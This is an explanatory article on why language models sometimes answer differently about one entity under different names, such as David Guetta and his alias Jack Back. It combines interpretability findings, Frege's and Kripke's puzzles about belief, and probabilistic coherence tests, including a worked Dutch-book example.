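# When language models represent one thing as two: incoherent beliefs and actions across names and descriptions

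## How a language model represents a thing with several names

A large language model is a program that learns to predict how a text continues by training on a very large body of text. Writers refer to most things in more than one way. A musician has a stage name and a legal name, a drug has a brand name and a generic one, and a city can be identified by its name or by an event that happened there. A model may learn one fact from sentences that use one name and another fact from sentences that use the other, and it does not always connect the two.

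Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, give an example from a dataset of such pairs. When they asked Pythia-12B, an open research model from 2023, for David Guetta's occupation, it correctly answered "DJ". When they asked for the occupation of Jack Back, a pseudonym of Guetta's, it answered "actor". But a model doesn't always answer best under the name an encyclopedia prefers. The same model gave the wrong sport for José García Castro, the title of the man's Wikipedia article, and the right one for Pepillo II, his other name.

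An *entity* is the thing in the world that a speaker talks about, such as a person. A *description* is any name or phrase that picks out an entity, such as "the founder of Paisley Park Records". An *alias* is a second name, such as "Jack Back", rather than a descriptive phrase. Two descriptions are *co-referring* when they pick out the same entity. A model has a *split representation* of an entity when it stores some information about it under one description and some under another, and cannot reliably retrieve under one what it stores under the other. Its *identity belief* is its belief that two descriptions are co-referring, which researchers measure by asking the model directly. "Belief" and "know" are shorthand throughout for what a model answers and the probability it assigns to each answer.

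### Tokens, layers and stored facts

Before a model receives text, software cuts it into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Most names become more than one token. For example, "Pietro Mennea", the name of an Italian sprinter, becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) found in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* that 87 percent of the names in a standard test collection had two or more tokens.

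The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of *layers*. The vector for one token at one layer is that token's *hidden state*. Each layer has two parts that add to the hidden state. Attention brings in information only from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP processes each token's state separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's state into a probability for every possible next token.

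The facts used in this computation can come from the model's parameters or from the prompt. The *parameters* are numbers, set in training, that determine how every layer computes and stay the same from one prompt to the next. If the prompt contains the sentence "Jack Back is David Guetta", attention can pick up the link from there. Otherwise, the model can use the link only if its parameters store it. *Fine-tuning* changes the parameters by training the model further on a smaller set of texts. Experimenters use it to teach a model new facts under a name they choose.

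A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property from a model's hidden states, such as which person a name refers to. A probe's success shows that the information is present, but *Before the Word* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) points out that the model may not use it.

*Activation patching* replaces a hidden state in one run of the model with the state from another run to see whether the output changes. A change is evidence that the state contributes to the output, but the size of the effect depends on choices such as how the experimenter measures it.

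### From a string of tokens to an entity

A model processing a token can attend only to that token and earlier ones, so it cannot determine what a name refers to until the name is nearly complete. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of the Space Needle. "Space" could begin many phrases, so the model has no basis for adding information about Seattle until it reaches "Needle". Information about an entity therefore tends to collect at the last token of its name.

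Language models join the pieces in their early layers, a process called *detokenization*. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) describes a set of neurons that respond to "Libertarian" when the word arrives as "Libert" and "arian". For longer names, the process spreads over several layers. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) traced it by taking the hidden state at the end of "Diana, Princess of Wales" from successive layers of Vicuna-13B and patching it into a second prompt that asked for a short description. With the state from the first two layers, the model described a country in the United Kingdom. With the state from layer 4 it described a title held by queens, with layer 5 the title of the wife of the Prince of Wales, and only with layer 6 Diana herself. This is a single chosen example, but across 400 entities, half famous and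 half obscure, the descriptions also grew closer to Wikipedia's through about the first five layers. They scored much lower for the obscure entities.

The model also adds facts about the entity at the end of its name. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-2 and GPT-J on questions that the models answered correctly. They converted the hidden state at the end of a name into the words that it made most probable. For "Joe Montana", the American football player, these included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". In the upper layers, close to half of the top fifty words appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The early MLPs were the main source of these facts. In later layers, attention at the end of the question extracts the fact asked for. When the researchers blocked attention from there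 to the name's tokens in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the model's answer fell by as much as 60 percent.

However, the hidden state of a name's last token does not always hold the whole name. Morand and colleagues trained a short prompt to make a model write out a name from that state. The best models, including Phi-2, recovered at most about 65 percent of names exactly. When Phi-2 could also see the original sentence, it recovered 93 percent. The lower figure somewhat understates what the state contains, since "New York City" counted as a failure where the text had "NYC". Still, the last token's state evidently lacks part of some names, which the model retrieves from the earlier text when needed. A name's frequency in training affected recovery more than its length in tokens.

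On this account, a model runs a procedure on whatever tokens it receives, and has no list of entities in which two names could point to the same entry. For Pythia-12B to answer "DJ" to the second question, its layers must have learned to supply facts about Guetta at the end of "Jack Back" as well as "David Guetta", though the names share no words.

When a model reads a descriptive phrase, it has to identify the thing from the phrase's content. Cárdenas Piepereit tested a simple version of this on three small models, using 200 ordinary nouns instead of named entities. He gave each model a definition that left out the word and checked whether the resulting hidden states carried information about it. Two methods showed that they did: measuring their similarity to the word's own state, and patching the states of the whole definition into another prompt. Patching a single state from a middle layer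 had only a weak effect, and the Patchscopes method performed near chance. These models therefore do link phrases to names, but the link seems more spread out than the single-token picture would suggest.

### Why training does not force two names together

Next-token training changes a model's parameters to make the words that follow in the training text more probable. The model learns what to predict after "David Guetta" from the text that follows that name, and what to predict after his alias "Jack Back" from the text that follows the alias. No term in the training objective rewards the model for treating the two names alike. A shared representation helps only where it improves prediction, as it would if many articles about Jack Back mentioned facts that the model had learned under "David Guetta". There may be few such articles for a rarely used alias.

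Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, make the stronger conjecture that transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, have no built-in tendency to represent one concept consistently across contexts. A person who reads about "the city that held the 2024 Summer Olympics" and later about the centre of political change in the French Revolution connects both with Paris. In Wang and Sun's view, a transformer would have to learn to make that connection, and may not. Their experiments use small models and artificial facts, and test entities that are the subject of one sentence and the answer in another, so the claim remains a conjecture for aliases, though a reasonable one.

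They also describe the opposite difficulty, which is keeping two people with similar names separate. Names are close to arbitrary, so unrelated people may have similar ones. When two names activate overlapping sets of neurons, a training step meant to change what the model stores about one person also changes what it stores about the other, in proportion to the overlap. The model may have answered wrongly about Jack Back because it confused him with Jack Black, a well-known actor whose name differs by one letter, but this is a guess that the answer alone cannot confirm.

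A model may still learn a shared representation for several names of the same thing, even though training does not require one. How often this happens is an empirical question.

### Four situations that look alike from outside

There are at least four reasons a language model might answer a question about something correctly under one name and incorrectly under another. The later sections depend on distinguishing these reasons, because only some involve a split representation and fewer still involve incoherence.

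The model may not know that the names refer to the same thing. Its representation is then split, but its answers need not conflict with its other beliefs. Someone who doesn't know that Jack Back is Guetta can consistently believe that Jack Back is an actor. Philosophers since Frege and Kripke have studied cases of this kind, and the Guetta example may well be one. Nishida and colleagues asked Pythia-12B yes-or-no questions about identity, such as whether "NYT" is an initialism for *The New York Times*. It was right on 33 percent of the true pairs and 71 percent of the false ones. That averages 52 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and a model that answered "no" 70 percent of the time regardless of the names would do about as well. The test therefore gives little reason to think that Pythia-12B knew who Jack Back was. A stronger model might do far better on the same questions,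 but it would have to be tested.

A model may also represent two names as referring to the same thing but fail to use that information. This case is more troubling because the model has the information needed to detect the conflict. Some evidence comes from names for the same entity in different languages. In *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested twelve open models on 2,619 facts in 17 languages, comparing the languages in pairs. Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B could translate at least one of the names in a fact, in at least one direction, more than 99 percent of the time. Yet they gave the right answer in both languages only 64 and 60 percent of the time, respectively.

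The gap overstates how often the models failed to use what they knew. Some of the missing answers were facts that the model did not know in any language, and a model could pass the translation test by translating the name of the answer, even if it could not translate the name in the question. A second experiment gives stronger evidence. Adding the English name in brackets after the foreign one raised the share of correct answers from 73 to 76 percent for Gemma and from 71 to 76 percent for Llama. The English name does not contain the answer, so the models must have known some facts that they could retrieve with the English name but not with the foreign one alone. It is less clear whether they could have translated the foreign name themselves in those cases.

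A third possibility is that the name is ambiguous and the model has answered correctly about a different entity. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes *ambiguity*, where one name fits several entities, from *variability*, where one entity has several names. "Obama" may be Barack or Michelle, and "Georgia" may be a country or an American state. A model that takes "Georgia" to mean the state and "Tbilisi's country" to mean the country has read the question differently from the person who asked it, but has made no mistake about either place. Experimenters can reduce this risk by adding context that fixes the reference or by leaving out ambiguous names. Nishida and colleagues removed every alias that was also the listed English name of an entity in Wikidata, a public database of facts. This filter would remove "Jack Back" if someone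 else were listed under that name, but not because of a similar name such as "Jack Black".

Finally, the answers may vary at random. Chatbots commonly draw each word from a probability distribution, so the same question can receive different answers. Even if a model always picks the most probable word, a small change in the prompt, such as a different name, can change its answer when two answers are almost equally probable. To check for this, a researcher can repeat the question under the *same* name, vary its wording, and see whether changing the name makes a larger difference than these do. Nishida and colleagues reran their whole test with reworded questions and found much the same pattern, with aliases and abbreviations causing more trouble than variant spellings. This is evidence against chance as the explanation for the pattern over thousands of pairs, but it does not show that any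 one pair, including Guetta and Back, would give the same two answers on another day.

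## When contradictory beliefs about one thing are reasonable

Suppose a language model answers that David Guetta is a DJ and that Jack Back is not. Both names belong to the same man, so one of the answers is false. That does not settle whether the model also reasoned badly, and philosophers have argued about the same question for people since the 1890s.

### Frege's puzzle

Hesperus is the bright body seen in the evening sky, and Phosphorus is the one seen in the morning. Both are the planet Venus, but people learned this only through astronomy. Until then, a careful observer could believe that Hesperus was a planet and that Phosphorus was not. In 1892 the German logician Gottlob Frege asked how two names for one thing can differ in this way. If a name only stood for its bearer, "Hesperus is Phosphorus" would be no more informative than "Hesperus is Hesperus".

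The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* presents the puzzle through Lois Lane, who doesn't know that her colleague Clark Kent is Superman. She sincerely accepts "Superman is strong" and "Clark Kent is not strong", so she seems to believe both. If a true report of someone's belief always stayed true when we replaced a name with another name for the same thing, Lois would also believe that Clark Kent is strong, which contradicts her belief that he is not. Since Lois is not irrational, the usual conclusion is that names are not interchangeable in reports of belief.

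### Pierre and the two Paderewskis

Kripke (1979), in *A Puzzle About Belief*, argued that this conclusion is premature, because the same problem arises without replacing one name with another. His argument uses only two principles, which people rely on whenever they report what others think. The principle of *disquotation* is that a normal speaker who, after reflection, sincerely assents to a sentence believes what it expresses. The principle of *translation* is that a sentence that is true in one language is still true when correctly translated into another.

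Pierre grows up in France speaking only French. He has heard that London is beautiful, and says "Londres est jolie". The two principles imply that he believes London is pretty. Later he moves to a run-down part of London and learns English from his neighbours, without translating to or from French. He learns to call the city "London", dislikes what he sees of it, and says "London is not pretty". Disquotation implies that he believes London is not pretty. He still stands by the French sentence, because he assumes Londres is some other city.

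Kripke looked for a way to avoid the contradiction and found none. If any French speaker has ever believed that London is pretty, Pierre did when he lived in France, and he insists that he has not changed his mind. It is just as hard to deny that he now believes London is not pretty. If an electric shock wiped out his memories of France and of French, he would be exactly like his neighbours, who do believe this, and losing his memory could not give him a new belief. So Pierre seems to have contradictory beliefs. Yet even a leading logician in his position could miss the mistake, because logic alone cannot show that the city he heard about in France is the one he lives in now. Pierre "lacks information, not logical acumen". Kripke left open whether Pierre believes that London is pretty.

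Pierre can also miss useful inferences. Suppose he had said in French only that if New York is pretty, London is too, and then in England came to believe that London is not pretty. Together these claims imply that New York is not pretty, but Pierre cannot draw that conclusion. From his point of view, the claims are about different cities, so combining them would be a fallacy.

Even if Pierre had learned the same facts under both names, he could still consistently treat them as names of different places. He might know Londres as the capital of "Angleterre" and London as the capital of "England", and think these are two countries. If something similar is true of language models, a model that gives the same answers about an entity under two names may still not have connected the names.

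Kripke's other case uses only one name. Peter hears of Paderewski, a famous pianist, and agrees that Paderewski had musical talent. In different company he hears of Paderewski, a Polish prime minister. Peter doubts that politicians are musical, so he concludes that these are two men and that the politician had no musical talent. The pianist and the prime minister were in fact the same man, so Peter takes the name to be ambiguous when it is not. A test that only substitutes one name for another would miss this kind of split, because both of Peter's beliefs use the same name. The experimenter would have to vary the description attached to the name, as in "the pianist Paderewski" and "the statesman Paderewski".

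Pierre and Peter can contradict themselves without a lapse in logic because they lack the identity belief, the belief that the two things they have in mind are one. If Pierre came to believe that Londres is London and kept his other two beliefs, he could work out that one of them was false, and he would have no excuse for keeping both. Likewise, a language model's conflicting answers are jointly incoherent only if its own identity belief rules out their both being true. An experimenter therefore has to measure that belief as well as the answers, and allow for the model's degree of confidence in each.

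Kripke's cases do not show that it is always reasonable to miss that two names refer to the same thing. Pierre had no evidence that "Londres" and "London" named the same city. If a model had been trained on thousands of sentences connecting two names and still did not connect them, it would have learned poorly, even if its beliefs were consistent.

### Three accounts of what Pierre believes

Frege answered that a name has a *sense*, which is a way of presenting the thing it names. "Hesperus" presents Venus as the evening star and "Phosphorus" presents it as the morning star, and what a person believes depends on these senses. On this view, Pierre believes one thing about the city he heard of in France and another about the city where he lives, and the two beliefs do not conflict.

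Kripke objected that people often have no such difference in mind. Cicero and Tully were the same Roman, but someone who associates only "a famous Roman orator" with each name can still wonder whether they were one man or two. Senses also vary from person to person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a report that many people believe Bob Smith will solve an important problem in physics. Each of them may think of Smith differently, so it is unclear which sense the report concerns. A defender of Frege can reply that their senses need only be similar enough, but then has to explain how similar.

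A rival view goes back to John Stuart Mill. Philosophers now often call it Russellian, after Russell's account of names in a stricter sense, although he took most ordinary names to be disguised descriptions. On this view a name contributes only its bearer to a proposition, so "Cicero was lazy" and "Tully was lazy" express the same proposition. Pierre's beliefs therefore contradict each other, but he is not to blame, because he grasps one proposition in two ways and cannot tell that it is the same one. The view has the awkward implication that Lois believes Clark Kent is strong, which she would deny. But it also counts beliefs like Pierre's as contradictory, and that matters to anyone who relies on the believer. If a model describes a drug as safe under its brand name and dangerous under its generic name, a patient has received conflicting advice, whether or not the model could have connected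 the two names.

Lewis (1981), in *What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe*, held that "Pierre believes that London is pretty" is true, but that the object of the belief is not the proposition that "London is pretty" expresses. He describes a possible world in which the beautiful city that Pierre heard about was Bristol. Someone had beautified it and renamed it after a Sir Ogdred Londer, and the French called it "Londres". Meanwhile London decayed into slums, and Pierre ended up there. Everything would have seemed to Pierre just as it does in our world, and everything he believes would have been true, but London would not have been pretty. So what Pierre believes can be true even where London is ugly.

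One might object that this world does not fit Pierre's beliefs, since he believes that London is pretty and in this world it isn't. Lewis replied that this objection assumes the content of a belief depends partly on the world outside the believer's head. If it does, we have no reason to expect a good logician to notice every contradiction in his beliefs, so the puzzle disappears.

Lewis did not offer a full analysis of belief reports, but we can use his argument to test whether a set of beliefs is consistent. Beliefs are consistent if they are all true in some possible world. Pierre's beliefs are consistent because they are all true in the Bristol world. If he also believed that Londres and London are the same city, there would be no possible world in which all his beliefs were true.

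### Beliefs in separate stores

Pierre lacks a fact, but other people have all the facts they need and still fail to put them together. In 1982, Lewis gave an example from his own life. He had once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs cannot all be true, and no further information is needed to see that.

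Egan's *Fragmented Models of Belief* adds behaviour to the story. When someone asks this Lewis which way is north, he points across the street if he is on the street, and along the track if he is on the train. He acts as if he had two sensible maps of Princeton, one for the street and one for the train, rather than one impossible map. It is hard to say what a man with one impossible map would do. Egan calls Lewis's beliefs *fragmented*, meaning that they sit in separate stores and each store guides only some of what he does.

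Fragmentation can occur without contradiction. Egan imagines Lucille, who cannot name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music* but, when asked whether it was Gretl, says "Yes, of course". She had the information, but only the second question brought it out. The models that Liu and colleagues tested resemble Lucille in that they answered more questions correctly when the English name appeared beside the foreign one.

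The philosophers Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo represent a fragmented believer with an *access table*, which pairs each way of asking for information with what the believer can supply when asked that way. This is an access table for an imagined model that knows who Jack Back is but does not use the fact:

| Question | What the imagined model can supply |
|---|---|
| What is David Guetta's occupation? | DJ |
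| What is Jack Back's occupation? | No correct answer |
| Is Jack Back a pseudonym of David Guetta? | Yes |

Such a table explains something only if each row covers many wordings. With a separate row for every wording, it could fit any behaviour and would just list the model's answers. Egan calls this an urgent problem for anyone who explains behaviour by fragmentation. A claim that a language model has a split should therefore predict its answers to questions nobody has asked yet. For example, if the model stores its information about Guetta only under his usual name, it should also have trouble with questions about Jack Back's nationality and birthplace.

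New information may also update one store of beliefs but not another. In Egan's example, a man's television goes off in a power cut, and he then goes upstairs to check his email on a desktop computer. He knows that the computer needs electricity, but he has updated only his beliefs about the television, not his beliefs about the computer.

Egan thinks fragmentation can be reasonable. Someone with an unreliable way of forming beliefs may do well to keep the resulting beliefs separate from everything else he believes. A person with limited time and memory also does not need to recall the streets of New Brunswick while driving through Baltimore. These defences seem weak for a split between two names, though. A driver's location helps determine which streets matter, but the same facts about a drug matter whichever name the patient uses for it.

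### Whether a language model has beliefs

Pierre and Lucille certainly have beliefs, but it is not obvious that a language model does. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) divide the question into whether a model has internal states that represent the world and whether it has stable dispositions to act on them.

Goldstein and Levinstein's case for internal representation includes Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers used probes on its hidden states to tell whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 percent. Changing those states can change the moves the model predicts, so it appears to use the information. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models do represent the world. They found the behaviour of models in games suggestive of dispositions to act, but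 the evidence inconclusive. They were writing about systems from 2024 and earlier.

Others have compared a language model to a library or a printing press, which passes on what people have written but has no beliefs of its own. On this view, a model that gives conflicting answers about Guetta and Jack Back would be no more incoherent than a library with two books that contradict each other, even though one of the books is wrong.

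Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend this view but also raise a problem for it. A photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare refers to him because the biography's author did. They argue that even new sentences from a language model can get their meaning from the training text in a similar way. New names are harder to explain. When they asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for that person and describe the person's life, it wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but if it is new, it cannot have got that reference from the training text.

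Lederman and Mahowald consider whether the reference could come from people in some other way. It could come from whoever wrote the prompt, but the name would seem to refer just as well if a random process had produced the same prompt. They think the most promising reply is that it comes from the reader. But if a reader's understanding were enough, marks the wind happened to make in sand could also refer to Shakespeare. If the model has intentions, it can introduce a name just as a person does, and they count this as some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions. The evidence is not decisive, because a defender of the library view can deny that "Marion Starlight" refers to anyone, and Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with that reply.

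They also explain a theory on which the question is easier to settle. According to *interpretationism*, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. A good explanation makes accurate predictions in a wide range of situations and is easy to apply. It can still be good if the system is somewhat inconsistent, as people are. If a model gave radically inconsistent answers to every question, an interpretationist would conclude that it had no beliefs. A split therefore counts somewhat against attributing beliefs to a model, and the more widespread such splits are, the more they count against it.

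Someone who finds this too generous can speak of *quasi-beliefs* instead. A model has a quasi-belief that Guetta is a DJ if it behaves as we would expect something with that belief to behave, whatever else real belief may require. "Belief" can stand for either notion in the study of split representations, because quasi-beliefs can also conflict and mislead people who rely on them.

### Four conditions for belief-like representations

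Researchers can look for evidence of a model's beliefs in its hidden states as well as in its behaviour. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions that an internal representation of truth should meet to count as a belief. A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

- *Accuracy*: what researchers decode from the representation is mostly true, on subjects where the model ought to know the facts.
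- *Coherence*: the decoded beliefs are logically consistent, or obey the laws of probability if they come in degrees, and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning does not change the belief.
- *Uniformity*: the same method of decoding works across different subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers.
- *Use*: the model relies on the representation in producing its output, so that altering it changes what the model writes.

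A split bears most directly on the coherence condition. If a model represents "David Guetta is a DJ" as true, "Jack Back is a DJ" as false and "Jack Back is David Guetta" as true, its beliefs are logically inconsistent. If it lacks the identity belief, whether it meets the condition depends on whether swapping the names preserves the sentence's meaning. The model fails on the Russellian view, which holds that the meaning stays the same, but may pass on Frege's view, which holds that it changes. Herrmann and Levinstein write that they want to measure a belief about the state of the world that a sentence expresses, not the sentence's surface features. If co-referring names count as surface features, even Pierre fails the condition. To separate faulty reasoning from missing information, a researcher therefore needs to check whether the model believes the names refer to the same thing, as well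 as whether it meets the condition.

Herrmann and Levinstein define uniformity across subjects, not names, so applying it here means extending it. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to distinguish true from false sentences about people under their usual names, and the probe stops working on sentences that use their aliases. The model may then represent truth differently in the two cases, which is the same kind of failure as a lack of uniformity across subjects. But a model's beliefs could conflict even if its representation of truth were uniform. It could represent truth the same way in both cases and still mark "Jack Back is a DJ" as false.

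A probe can also make errors that the model does not. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that other researchers had trained to detect a model's beliefs. The probes were more than 80 percent accurate on a set of common facts, but accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent when the test included negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes had probably learned some other property that correlated with truth in the original sentences. A probe that gives different readings for two names could have a similar flaw, so its readings need support from the model's answers or from a test of use.

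### Answers from separate conversations

Researchers often ask a model about one name in one conversation and about the other name in another. As Herrmann and Levinstein note, a model starts each conversation in the same state, with no memory of earlier ones. One could therefore object that if no single conversation contained both beliefs, perhaps no single agent held both, and the two answers are like the testimony of two witnesses who disagree. Egan raises a related problem about people, whose beliefs might be so severely fragmented that there is more than one agent, such as one that controls the body by day and another that controls it by night. He doubts that it is easy to draw the line between one fragmented agent and several agents.

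The identical starting state also provides the best reply to the objection. Before either conversation begins, the model's parameters determine how likely it is to give each answer to each question. A person who gives one answer on Monday and another on Tuesday may have changed his mind, but a model whose parameters have not changed cannot have done so. Its answers are evidence about a single state, just as Lucille's answers are evidence about what she knew before anyone asked. This reply treats the model, rather than the conversation, as the believer. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a model's beliefs should be over time, but that question does not arise for two conversations with the same parameters.

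The reply applies only to what the model's parameters store. If one user writes that Jack Back is David Guetta and another writes that he is not, the model may go along with each of them, and the conflict is then between the users. A fair comparison therefore uses the same instructions both times and includes no facts about the entity in the prompt. It also compares the probabilities of the answers, not just one answer from each conversation.

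A critic who still thinks each conversation is a separate believer can ask about both names in one conversation. If the model affirms the identity there and still gives conflicting answers, the objection no longer applies. If the conflict disappears, the result is harder to interpret, because seeing the two names together may have brought out a fact the model would not otherwise have used, as hearing "Gretl" did for Lucille. Someone who knows only one of the names would not be able to give the model that prompt.

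## A test of joint incoherence, with numbers

Pierre could reasonably hold conflicting beliefs about London because he did not think Londres was the same city. A language model might be fairly sure, but not certain, that Jack Back is David Guetta. It might also have some degree of confidence that each is a DJ. Philosophers call a degree of belief a *credence* and express it as a probability from 0 to 1. Elementary probability determines how far a model's credences about two names can differ before they conflict.

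Let *a* and *b* be two descriptions, *F* and *G* two properties, and *q* the model's credence that *a* is *b*. Coherent credences meet two conditions:

- *The limit on the gap*: P(*a* is *F*) and P(*b* is *F*) differ by at most 1 − *q*.
- *The floor for the combined claim*: P(*a* is both *F* and *G*) is at least P(*a* is *F*) + P(*b* is *G*) + *q* − 2.

Credences that break either condition are *jointly incoherent*. The derivation is elementary, and the credences in the examples about Guetta are invented.

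### The limit on the gap

If Guetta is a DJ and Jack Back is not, they must be different men, because one man cannot both be a DJ and not be one. So the probability that Guetta is a DJ and Jack Back is not can be at most 1 − *q*, the probability that they are different men.

The probability that Guetta is a DJ is the probability that both he and Jack Back are DJs plus the probability that only Guetta is. The first is at most the probability that Jack Back is a DJ, and the second is at most 1 − *q*, as just shown. So the probability that Guetta is a DJ can exceed the probability that Jack Back is by at most 1 − *q*. The same argument works with the names exchanged, so the two probabilities can differ by at most 1 − *q*.

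Suppose a model has a credence of 0.9 that Guetta is a DJ, 0.3 that Jack Back is, and 0.95 that they are the same man. The first two credences can differ by at most 0.05, but they differ by 0.6, so the three are jointly incoherent. The first two would be coherent with a credence of 0.4 or lower that the men are the same.

*Probabilistically coherent credences despite opacity* (List, 2023) discusses someone who does not know that George Orwell was Eric Blair's pen name, and who has a credence of 0.8 that Orwell is a writer and 0.1 that Blair is. By the limit on the gap, these credences are coherent if the person's credence that Orwell is Blair is at most 0.3. But philosophers often define a proposition as the set of possible worlds where it is true, and under that definition the credences are incoherent. Since Orwell is Blair, the worlds where Orwell is a writer are the same worlds where Blair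 is, and one set of worlds can have only one probability.

List avoids this by building the "worlds" out of whatever the person cannot rule out. The method also works for a model that is unsure of an identity. The sentences "Guetta is a DJ", "Jack Back is a DJ" and "Guetta is Jack Back" can be true or false in eight combinations. Two of these are impossible even for someone who knows nothing about music, because the identity sentence is true but only one of the other two is. The model's credences in the three sentences are coherent if some division of a total probability of 1 among the other six combinations produces them.

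### Three bets that lose whatever happens

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that guarantees one side a loss. The idea goes back to a passing remark by the philosopher Frank Ramsey, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*. Someone can make a Dutch book against any believer whose credences break the laws of probability, if the believer will trade bets at prices equal to those credences. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes using this fact to check a language model's stated probabilities without needing to know the right answers.

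Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, state the usual assumption about prices. If a model has a credence of 0.9 in a claim, it should be willing to pay up to 0.9 for a bet that returns 1 if the claim is true, or to sell that bet for 0.9 or more. A bettor who knows the model's three credences, and nothing else about Guetta, can then make these trades:

- sell the model a bet on "Guetta is a DJ" for 0.90
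- buy from the model a bet on "Jack Back is a DJ" for 0.30
- buy from the model a bet on "Guetta is not Jack Back" for 0.05

The model pays 0.90 and receives 0.35, so it starts 0.55 behind and never recovers this amount. The table gives its gain or loss on each bet in the six possible cases.

| What turns out to be true | "Guetta is a DJ" | "Jack Back is a DJ" | "Guetta is not Jack Back" | Total |
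|---|---|---|---|---|
| One man, a DJ | +0.10 | −0.70 | +0.05 | −0.55 |
| One man, not a DJ | −0.90 | +0.30 | +0.05 | −0.55 |
| Two men, only Guetta a DJ | +0.10 | +0.30 | −0.95 | −0.55 |
| Two men, both DJs | +0.10 | −0.70 | −0.95 | −1.55 |
| Two men, neither a DJ | −0.90 | +0.30 | −0.95 | −1.55 |
| Two men, only Jack Back a DJ | −0.90 | −0.70 | −0.95 | −2.55 |

If the names belong to one man, the two bets about DJs either both pay out or both fail, and the bettor keeps the difference in price. The bet on "Guetta is not Jack Back" covers the bettor in case they are two men. That bet costs 0.05, so the bettor could not have made a guaranteed profit from the model if the price difference had been 0.05 or less.

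The guaranteed loss also measures how incoherent the credences are. Each of the three bets has a stake of 1, so the loss is about 0.18 per unit staked. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) shows that the largest guaranteed loss per unit equals the distance to the nearest coherent credences. So at least one of the model's three credences would have to change by 0.18 or more. Changing each by 0.19, to 0.71, 0.49 and 0.76, would make them coherent. Andrews and Sarkar asked fifteen models for the probabilities of movements in share prices, and the average guaranteed loss ranged from 0.002 per unit for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.20 for Mistral Small 3.2.

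Nobody has to bet, and the encyclopedia also points out that a bettor could reverse every trade and hand the incoherent believer a guaranteed profit. Herrmann and Levinstein note that a language model cannot receive a payment, and that it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could. Betting is therefore a poor way to find out a model's credences, and the prospect of losing bets doesn't give us much reason to object to them.

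Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, argues that the loss only illustrates an existing fault, valuing one thing in two ways at once, which he calls *divided-mind inconsistency*. An objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that not all incoherence is of this kind. A person who is less than certain of a mathematical theorem breaks some versions of the laws of probability without valuing anything in two ways. The objection matters little when one thing has two names, because the fault in question is then valuing one thing in two ways.

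Incoherence also makes the model's credences less accurate, which is a reason to avoid it that does not involve money. A common measure of a forecast's error is the square of the difference between the credence and the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. If the model changed its credences to 0.71, 0.49 and 0.76, the sum of its three squared errors would fall by at least 0.10 in every row of the table, so the new credences are more accurate whoever Jack Back is and whatever he does.

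### The floor for the combined claim

The limit on the gap applies to credences about the same property. But a model may have learned a different fact under each name, and then the question is whether it can combine them. Suppose it has a credence of 0.95 that David Guetta is French, 0.95 that Jack Back records house music, and 0.95 that they are the same man. How confident should it be that Guetta is French and records house music?

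The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives a theorem that answers this. Call 1 minus the probability of a claim its *uncertainty*. When a conclusion follows from some premises, its uncertainty is at most the sum of theirs. This is because the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the premises' uncertainties. Here each of the three premises has an uncertainty of 0.05, so the combined claim has an uncertainty of at most 0.15, and the model's credence in it must be at least 0.85. In general, the floor on this credence is P(*a* is *F*) + P(*b* is *G*) + *q* − 2.

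The encyclopedia states the theorem for a simple logic with no names in it. Applying it here requires the added premise that whatever is true of a thing under one name is true of it under another. That premise is certain, so it adds no uncertainty.

A floor of 0.85 permits any credence of 0.85 or higher. If the three premises were independent, the probability that all were true would be 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.86. The floor is lower because it allows for the worst case, in which no two premises are false together. The floor falls as the premises become less certain or more numerous. It is zero for three premises with credences of two-thirds, and for twenty premises at 0.95. The test is therefore useful only for short inferences from claims the model is confident about.

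Suppose the model's credence in the combined claim is 0.4, which is 0.45 too low. This looks like the failure behind a wrong answer to a *two-hop question*, which requires joining two facts through an entity that the question doesn't name. But the use of two names may not be the cause, since people and models can also be incoherent about combinations when there is only one name. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) gives the example of Joachim, who is 60 percent confident that Sarah is an astrophysicist and a climate activist, but only 30 percent confident that she is an astrophysicist.

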